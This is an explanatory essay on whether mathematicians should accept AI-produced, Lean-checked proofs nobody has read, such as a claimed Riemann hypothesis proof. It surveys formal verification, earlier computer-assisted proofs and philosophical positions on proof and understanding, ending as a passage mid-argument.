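# Trusting AI-produced mathematics that people cannot check: acceptance, release and credit

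## How mathematicians have accepted proofs, and what changed in 2026

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given assumptions that mathematicians already accept. For most of the subject's history, people wrote proofs and other people checked them. In the second half of 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs for some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Some of these proofs are millions of lines of computer code that software has checked but nobody has read in full. Mathematicians disagree about whether to believe such results, whether to publish and build on them, how the companies that own the systems should release them, and whose names should go on them.

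### What counts as a proof

In practice, mathematicians accept an argument as a proof when experts can check it and fail to find a mistake. The argument can leave out steps that trained readers can fill in. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician would write the numbers as 2x and 2y and note that their sum is 2(x + y). Research papers leave out more, using phrases like "by a standard argument" and citations of earlier papers to replace pages of reasoning.

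Logicians use the word "proof" more strictly, to mean a finite chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For the even numbers, such a chain would have to prove from the axioms of arithmetic that 2x + 2y equals 2(x + y). The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do that by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it.

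Mathematicians have long assumed that a good ordinary proof could be expanded into a formal one with enough patience, but until recently almost nobody did this.

### From announcement to accepted theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how mathematicians usually come to accept a proof. Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, in three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. Kevin Buzzard, now a number theorist at Imperial College London, was then a second-year graduate student. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he recalls that he found the first lecture incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

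From a lecture, an audience can learn only that a serious person has a serious argument. Referees, the experts a journal asks to examine a manuscript, checked the text afterwards. One of them, Wiles's Princeton colleague Nicholas Katz, asked questions that led to the discovery of a gap. Wiles needed more than a year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that the proof published in 1995 was about 129 pages long and took months of painstaking work to verify. *Historias de la IA* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, asks whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, will be the "Katz 2.0" of AI.

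Checking continued after publication. Other number theorists wrote their own accounts of the argument, found different routes through it and extended its methods to new problems, and any of them might have noticed an error. By 2026 Buzzard was 99.9% confident in the proof, and he said that most of his colleagues would put their confidence at 100%.

Most theorems get much less attention than this. A journal may send an ordinary paper to one or two referees, who often check the main ideas and the suspicious places and take the routine parts on trust. No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this dependence a "trust bottleneck". Buzzard worries about papers in his own field that assume results merely "known to the experts". Referees also judge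 whether a paper is interesting. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge this separately from correctness, and gave 17 plus 18 equals 35 as an example of a theorem that is correct but dull.

### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software in which someone writes every definition and every step of a proof as code, so that a machine can check it. Several exist, including Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, which had the name Coq until 2025. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

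`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb`

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. It means that if natural numbers a and b are both even (hypotheses `ha` and `hb`), then a + b is even. The proof after `:=` is short because it cites a theorem already proved in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib also defines `Even` to mean that a number equals r + r for some r. If that definition were wrong, the theorem would still pass the check but would mean something else.

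Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017, and human experts review what goes into it. Hales reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors.

When Lean processes a theorem, it expands the proof into elementary logical steps and passes them to the kernel, the small part of the program that checks whether a proof is valid. Most of Lean's other machinery helps people write proofs. An error in that machinery or by the proof's author should not cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. Separately written programs, called independent checkers, can then recheck the same steps. A mathematician who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions behind it, even if the proof is 17 million lines long.

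Lean's axioms belong to type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn their subject using set theory. Both systems grew out of a contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in 1901 when he considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Set theory's later axioms forbid the construction of such a set, while type theory makes it a grammatical error to write one down. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which Hales cites as reassurance, shows how to translate each system into the other if set theory is given some extra axioms about very large infinities.

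Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics so that a proof assistant can check it. When an AI does the rewriting, it is called autoformalization. Until 2025, people did nearly all formalization by hand, which was slow but sometimes worthwhile. In 2021, for example, the leading mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a complicated new proof of his, and they confirmed it.

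### Three earlier proofs that few people could check

Long before 2026, mathematicians had to decide how to treat proofs too long for a person to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that it cannot contain any of them, because one could shrink the arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours and use that colouring to four-colour the original. A computer ran for more than a thousand hours to establish this second step.

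Readers could follow the strategy of the four-colour proof but could not redo its cases by hand. Some mathematicians complained that they learned nothing from the proof about why four colours suffice, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it had brought something like experimental evidence into mathematics. Later proofs increased confidence in the result. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas produced a cleaner computer proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq.

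The classification of finite simple groups raised a different problem, because people wrote nearly all of the proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, declared it finished in the early 1980s, but one large case rested on a manuscript that its author had never completed. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. For the two decades in between, mathematicians used the classification freely, relying on the word of a small circle of specialists, some of whom knew about the gap. None of the results that depended on it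 turned out to be wrong. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile set out to write a single, more orderly proof, partly out of concern that the people who understood the original would eventually be gone.

The Kepler conjecture is the most instructive case for the present dispute. It holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It reduced a question about infinitely many spheres to a very large but finite set of optimization problems, which computers then solved. The submission had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, assigned twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the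 proof was correct. They had found no error in the parts they examined but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal still published the text in 2005.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. In 2003 he had started a project to turn the whole argument, including the calculations, into a formal proof, and a large team finished it in 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle. By Hales's figures, it took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. The formal proof settled what the referees had left open, but only sixteen years after the announcement, even though Hales could explain the argument's design.

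### 2025 and 2026 in outline

Autoformalization removed most of that delay. The first four entries below are among the milestones that Hales lists.

- **September 2025:** The company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, with people stepping in whenever the system got stuck.
- **January 2026:** Josef Urban reported the autoformalization of large parts of a standard topology textbook, 130,000 lines in two weeks.
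- **March 2026:** Math Inc. autoformalized the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines that later pruning cut to 200,000.
- **May 2026:** A group at Meta autoformalized a large part of 26 mathematical textbooks.
- **4 September 2026:** Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in more than 13.4 million lines of Lean that Buzzard compiled and checked himself, as he reported on Xena.
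- **8 September 2026:** OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model closed to the public, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, a Lean-checked result that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described as "not without controversy".
- **6 October 2026:** OpenAI published about 720 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, with Lean proofs for many of them but not all, an event it described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.
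- **20 November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct.
- **23 November 2026:** Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains as a simpler variant of the problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.
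- **2 December 2026:** Anthropic released a counterexample, credited to an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself; the proof passed three kernels in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

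Up to 4 September, the machines were formalizing proofs that people already had. Buzzard wrote that mathematically the Fermat formalization "tells us essentially nothing", since it followed the early literature faithfully and hardly anyone had doubted the theorem. It was interesting for its speed. From 8 September, the theorems were new. For the Kepler conjecture, people had an argument first, then a partial check by referees, and finally a formal proof, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that checking a major proof usually takes months, and that this one passed within a day. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, observed that nobody had yet understood the proof at that point.

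### Four questions and four positions

Much of the argument since then has run together four questions that the older cases help to pull apart.

A theorem that has passed Lean is true, as long as its formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies the correctness of the VP ≠ VNP proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. The October manuscripts that came without Lean proofs lack this certification.

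The October release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, reacted. She had worked towards the theorem for many years, but she found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI, and its central construction alien. She could learn from the Lean certificate that the conjecture was true, but she still wanted to know why, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

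Mathematicians have never required a proof before using a result. As Yates points out, they had already proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those became unconditional in November. Group theorists went further and used the classification of finite simple groups as a finished theorem while part of it was missing. AI results also raise a social question, because others may want to build on a new proof at once, while the people who found it or are trying to explain it may want time.

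Mathematicians credit the proof of the four-colour theorem to Appel and Haken, and nobody proposed crediting the computer too, because Appel and Haken had designed everything it did. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that found the argument itself, possibly by extending ideas from other people's papers.

Four positions have formed around these questions:

1. A machine-checked proof should be accepted as it stands, whoever or whatever wrote it and whether or not anyone can follow it.
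2. A proof that nobody understands has not done its job, because the purpose of proving theorems is to give people understanding.
3. Mathematicians should accept the result now and reward digestion, the work of explaining it, simplifying it and connecting it to the rest of the subject.
4. Laboratories should not use closed models to solve mathematicians' open problems, or should at least release the results on terms that the mathematical community sets.

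## First position: a machine-checked proof should be accepted as it stands

On this view, once Lean has verified a proof and somebody has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, mathematicians should treat the theorem as established. It makes no difference whether a professor or a model wrote the proof, or whether anyone can follow it.

Much of the case comes from mathematicians who turned to proof assistants because ordinary checking had failed them. One of them, Hales, spent eleven years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture after his referees gave up. On 9 October 2026, three days after the October release, he wrote that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and will probably never look at the proof.

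The argument has four steps:

1. To accept a theorem is to accept that it is true, so that other people can use it.
2. A reader can trust a proof assistant's small kernel without trusting whoever wrote the proof.
3. Human referees, whose approval mathematicians already treat as good enough, miss errors.
4. A machine check is therefore at least as good a reason to accept a theorem as a referee's report.

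### Telling the true papers from the false ones

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the incorrect one, and checking a research paper can be nearly as hard as writing one. Raising the accuracy to 99.999% would not help, because he still couldn't tell which theorems were safe to build on. He then imagines an AI that produces only ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. Assuming he can read the formal statements well enough to know that they express what he wants, he would use this AI "enthusiastically".

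The October release came close to the first of these scenarios, because only about 45% of the manuscripts included Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error. Anyone who wanted to build on one of those three in October would have had to find the error themselves.

Kontorovich grants that some human papers contain errors too, perhaps more than one in a hundred. But readers have learned to judge human papers by how carefully the author writes, how the argument handles edge cases and whether it uses standard techniques in standard ways. If a single model writes all 100 papers, he argues, those signs no longer separate the good ones from the bad one. He overstates the point when he concludes that any error rate above zero makes a tool unusable, since mathematicians have always worked from a literature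 with mistakes in it. He is right, though, that readers can identify the good papers by their formal proofs but not by a model's good prose.

By the same reasoning, whether a theorem is true does not depend on who proved it. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who imagines an AI that reads the literature and solves problems by itself. If the AI also formalized its solutions, Gowers writes, there would be "no serious doubt about their correctness".

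### Trusting the kernel instead of the author

Readers of a prose proof don't check every step, so they need some trust in its author. The kernel checks every step, and it rejects an invalid one whether it comes from a Fields medallist or from a model that is guessing. This could help people as well as machines. The Simons Foundation points out that mathematicians can build on a formalized result wherever it appeared, so an author has less need of a famous name or journal.

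Accepting a machine-checked proof still requires some trust, including trust in Lean's logic. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare that logic with standard set theory plus an axiom supplying infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. They show that the two systems prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement, so a mathematician who is comfortable with those infinities takes on no extra risk from Lean's logic when accepting a Lean proof of it.

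A reader must also trust the formal statement and the program that checks the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents found bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, and that Lean now ships with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs. Buzzard, writing on Xena, calls a Lean check an important signal but wants people to run some tests first when an AI wrote the code. Defenders of this position can accept both cautions, because neither requires anyone to read the proof.

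### How often human checking fails

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, came to this position through his own mistakes, which he described in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. In 1992–93 he had written a paper that supported much of his later work on motivic cohomology, which applies ideas from topology to the shapes defined by polynomial equations. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker lemma was enough, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006.

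The other mistake lasted longer. Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a result in 1989, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson claimed to have a counterexample. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the error. Voevodsky believed he was right until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers had stopped using the result, but nobody challenged two authors with strong reputations.

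Voevodsky concluded that when a trusted author writes a difficult technical argument that resembles correct ones, it is "hardly ever checked in detail". According to Nautilus, he made two errors in about 60 papers. That is a good record, and neither error seems to have done much lasting damage to the field. He worried about the mathematics he wanted to do next, which was even more complicated. He largely stopped pursuing it and began working on proof assistants. By 2014 he was using one for his own mathematics, and in his lecture slides, *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky 2014), he predicted that proof assistants would "sooner or later" become the norm.

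One mathematician's experience can't establish how common such errors are, and the available surveys are rough. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Lamport (2019) went through 84 reviews of published papers by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who read what he reviewed unusually carefully. Bergman had found errors in 28 of the papers. In 11 papers, about 13% of the 84, a stated result was wrong, not just its proof. Errors also spread between papers, and two contained false theorems because they relied on results from two other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Lamport wrote the note partly to correct his own claim, made in talks, that about a third of published papers contain false theorems. The sample covers one reviewer and mostly one field, ring theory, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were only misprints.

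*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) covers far more papers but gives less evidence about refereeing. An AI-based system scanned more than 65,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv and reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler. But arXiv does not referee the papers it posts, so many of these errors may never have got past a referee.

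The most informative evidence comes from the *Annals of Mathematics*, which published the Kepler proof. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives formal statements of the main results of 50 papers published there since 2020. Seven of the results were false as printed because they omitted an assumption. Nearly all these slips were trivial. One theorem, for instance, gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a quantity. When that quantity is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails, so the theorem needs to state that the quantity is at least 2.

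After the group repaired the statements, outside teams using AI submitted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 by 2 October 2026. This reflects well on the referees of the *Annals*, at least for theorems that are fairly easy to state in Lean, because the results they accepted were nearly all true or very close to true. It doesn't show that the published proofs were sound, since a team could prove a theorem in its own way. AI audits also found errors in 11 of the group's own 50 formal statements before release, which is why the first position depends on somebody reading the statement carefully.

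A referee's approval, at least at a leading journal, is therefore good evidence that something very close to the printed theorem is true, but weaker evidence that every step of the proof works. A kernel checks every step, and the argument for accepting machine-checked proofs requires only that the kernel do at least as well as the referees.

### Mathematicians who check their own papers

Some researchers now routinely use Lean on their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, the analyst Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in autumn 2025. He says he was probably the worst student in it, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that an AI had formalized his papers correctly. In February 2026 his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont suggested having language models write the Lean code, and within a month they had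 formalized two of their joint papers. More than a dozen people in their research community have since done the same. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has now produced several million lines of it.

Taylor's reasons are practical. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations usually has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end, and a mistake in one can endanger the whole project. He uses Lean to check the parts as "checkpoints", which lets him take bigger risks with the rest.

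These mathematicians' experience shows that working researchers, and not only enthusiasts for formal proof, now treat a machine check as a good reason to believe a theorem, even when an AI wrote nearly all of the code. But they already understand what they are checking, so their experience doesn't show that people should accept proofs nobody understands.

### What a check leaves open

People can accept a theorem as true and still find it dull. Kontorovich himself has pointed out that Lean will verify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that people still have to decide what deserves a place in a journal.

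A machine check also doesn't explain why a theorem holds. Taylor uses autoformalization to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct, but says that formalizing a proof by hand, to the standard of Mathlib, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it.

A check also can't show that a result is new. Lean would have accepted the Fermat code even if its author had presented the theorem as new. A person or another program has to search the literature to find out whether an idea already appears in someone else's paper.

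### Whether trusting a program makes mathematics empirical

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has verified. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Strictly speaking, he says, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

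Tymoczko objected to the four-colour proof because of a similar worry. He thought anyone who believed the theorem was also assuming that carefully written programs give true answers. People can learn that only from experience, as they learn that a thermometer is accurate. Philosophers, however, had traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning justified by reasoning alone.

The philosopher Tyler Burge answered this in 1998 by considering an ordinary long proof. On page 40, a mathematician uses a lemma proved on page 3, remembering that it was proved but no longer holding the proof in mind. If relying on memory were a kind of experiment on one's own brain, few long proofs would count as pure reasoning. Burge holds that memory only keeps the earlier step available, along with its justification. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes his term for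 this, "purely preservative", which means that the process neither adds to the justification nor weakens it. Memory can fail, but a person may rely on it unless there is some reason for doubt.

Burge treated Appel and Haken's program in the same way. The program worked through the cases as they would have by hand, they understood what it was doing at each stage, and they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning. A language model is different, because nobody can say what reasoning, if any, its calculations carry out. But under the first position, people have to trust the kernel rather than the model, and the kernel applies known rules one step at a time, much as a patient logician would.

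Burge had earlier made a similar case for relying on other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he argued that a person may accept what someone else says unless there is reason not to, because speech is a sign of a rational mind and rational minds generally present the truth. In 1993 he also held that testimony can sometimes give purely a priori knowledge. He later decided this was a large mistake, because people have to hear or read the words, so knowledge gained from others is always at least slightly empirical.

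The same reasoning seems to cover an on-screen message that Lean has accepted a proof. If so, Burge's retreat weakens the claim that a machine check gives purely a priori knowledge. It equally weakens that claim for a referee's report and for any theorem that a mathematician cites without having worked through the proof. Group theorists relied on other people's word in this way when they used the classification of finite simple groups. Friedman's standard is consistent, but a mathematician who applied it to people as well as to programs would know very few of the theorems cited in a typical research paper.

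## Second position: a proof that nobody understands has not done its job

People who hold this view can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true but object to treating the matter as settled. They argue that mathematicians prove theorems to find out why they are true, and that a proof nobody can follow shows only that the theorem is true. Some even deny that it is a proof.

### A theorem without an explanation

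When Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November, he posted a short note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. He wrote that the paper was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. The following Monday he admitted on X that the page count was a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, and that most of the material would probably be unnecessary. When Landymore's article appeared on 28 November, mathematicians still had no explanation in ordinary language.

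Buzzard told The Register that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," a remark that *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) repeats. In July he had explained to Fortune (2026) what he means by knowing why. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he can reject the answer without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. A successful check in Lean doesn't give anyone this kind of understanding, which for Buzzard means grasping the idea behind a result well enough to work the result out again for oneself.

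### What De Toffoli and Duede ask of a proof

De Toffoli and Duede give the fullest philosophical version of the complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. For most of history, they write, people who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Those ideas grew out of existing mathematics, and other mathematicians could build on them. Readers did not have to take anyone's word for the result, because in principle they could check the proof on their own.

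Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and the usual reason for trusting them is that someone could expand a good one into a formal proof. This makes formal proof seem like the ideal that written proofs approximate. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI formalizations might lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. According to the article's introduction, a proof should be shareable, be intelligible and give people insight, and the AI proofs meet none of these standards.

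In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) had already defined "shareable". An argument is shareable if human minds with the right training could grasp its content, and why it is supposed to be correct, from some presentation of it, even one that leaves steps out. A proof is then "a correct deductive argument for a mathematical conclusion from accepted premises that is shareable". She requires shareability because a valid chain of logic could have as many steps as there are atoms in the universe. An alien with a vast memory might follow it easily but be unable to pass it on to us.

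The definition is broader than it may look. It uses the plural "minds", so a community can grasp a proof in pieces even if no single person grasps the whole. De Toffoli (2024) says in *Proofs for a Price* that excluding proofs with large automated computations would be "too restrictive". She also allows that an argument can be a proof before anyone, including its author, has recognised it as one.

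By this definition, nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof is a proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that one person would need more than 13 working years just to read the code. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in about seven weeks, so length alone doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on whether people could understand the ideas in the code if they worked at it. Nobody had done so by the end of November, but that shows very little, because the release was only a week earlier.

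### Tymoczko: taking in the whole argument

De Toffoli built her definition by revising Tymoczko's. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his 1979 argument that a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. He thought the four-colour proof was convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" for two different abilities: taking in an argument as a whole and checking it step by step. A later philosopher, Bassler, called these global and local surveyability. Readers could take in the four-colour proof as a whole, though they couldn't check it step by step. In November 2026 nobody could give a comparable overview of the Riemann argument, which makes it a harder case than the one that troubled Tymoczko.

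Even so, Tymoczko concluded only that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has changed what "proof" means, not that the theorem was unproved. Paul Teller answered in 1980 that the meaning had not changed, because Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. Teller argued that a good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the usual sense when a reader can't follow it, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's argument differently when no mathematician can follow it. Dag Prawitz later took a position between them, agreeing with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only partly through reasoning, but arguing that a computer's report of a proof could deserve more trust than a person's.

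### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis: a proof is a message

In the same year, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) used mathematics as a model in an attack on the formal verification of software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that a proof is first of all a message. A mathematician with a new proof tells colleagues about it. If they find it believable, the author writes it up and referees read it. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a basic theorem about square numbers and remainders, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. The community regards a theorem as established only after it has gone through this whole process.

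They argued that a formal verification can't go through this process because nobody can really read one, so people must either believe it as "a pure act of faith" or not believe it at all.

This has failed as a prediction about confidence. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof within a day, and they had grounds for it, because they had rerun the check. One of the paper's own examples also counts against its claim. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had published contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. The Americans prevailed only because a third group's proof agreed with theirs. A proof assistant would have rejected the bad step. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a book of classics,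 one of Lewis's colleagues objected to its "polemical overreach".

The three authors were closer to right about absorption. Mathematicians could use the Riemann hypothesis immediately, but they could not yet restate the proof in their own terms or apply its ideas in other fields.

This need not be true of every formal proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity but denied that formal verification is opposed to it. Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). He says that people who formalize mathematics come to understand it better, and that their work records that understanding.

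Scholze's experience supports Nuccio. As De Toffoli recounts, Scholze feared that nobody except himself and his co-author Dustin Clausen had read their key proof carefully, and that even refereeing might not change this. Lean users formalized most of the proof in six months. Scholze said afterwards that he had not understood why the argument worked until the formalization showed him that it replaced a problem about the real numbers with a better-behaved one about the integers. But the people who wrote that formalization had to think about each part as they went, which nobody has to do when a model writes the code.

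### Thurston: what mathematicians want

Defenders of this position quote the Fields medallist William Thurston more than anyone else. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems. He compared meeting a quota to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes by computer and soon finding that the printout was not what they wanted. In his view, the dispute over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubt, because people believed the theorem but still wanted to understand it. According to Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, everyone is satisfied that four colours suffice, but there is still no proof that lets a reader see why.

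An episode from Thurston's own career is closely relevant to 2026. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston believed plenty of good questions remained. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which assumed background knowledge that few readers had. He had also thought people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and have theorems of their own to prove. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent out informal notes instead, eventually to about 1,200 people.

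One man's memory of one subject is weak evidence. But in his account, the field shrank because results arrived faster than other people could absorb them, even though the results came from a person they could contact.

Thurston's essay supports this position less than the quotations suggest. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people often forget that he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for announcing a great theorem without publishing a full proof, so he was arguing for informal understanding against a demand for more rigour. He said explicitly that he was not criticizing formal proofs, and he expected programs for writing them to become a standard tool.

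Thurston also trusted experts' understanding a good deal. He cited Wiles's work on Fermat, which specialists had quickly come to believe "on the basis of high-level ideas". He submitted the essay in October 1993, before most mathematicians had heard about the gap in the proof. The high-level ideas survived, but the proof had to be repaired. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from what worked for him.

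### Rav: what a proof contains besides its theorem

The philosopher Yehuda Rav gave a different reason for caring about proofs in his 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* He imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could instantly and infallibly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians who relied on it would stop proving things, and Rav thought this would be a disaster for them, because they keep most of their knowledge in proofs and develop new methods and concepts by trying to prove things. He compared proofs to a network of roads and theorems to the bus stops on it.

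Rav's best example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians trying to prove it developed sieve methods, which number theorists now use on many other problems. If Pythiagora had answered "yes" at the start, they would have known that the conjecture was true but would not have developed those methods.

The mathematicians Steven Strogatz and Emily Riehl discussed a similar prospect on Science Friday. Strogatz expects that computers will soon act like oracles, producing correct mathematics that people can't understand. Riehl replied that mathematicians would find such an oracle unsatisfactory.

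But the Lean code for the Riemann proof contains every step, unlike an answer from the oracle Pythiagora, which comes without reasons. Somebody may therefore be able to extract a new method from the code, if there is one. Rav's argument is thus a reason to study the code, and it would count fully against the proof only if that study found nothing that people could use elsewhere.

### What follows from these arguments

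A critic of the Riemann proof might be claiming that it is not a proof, that nobody should accept it, or that it has little value. These claims need different premises.

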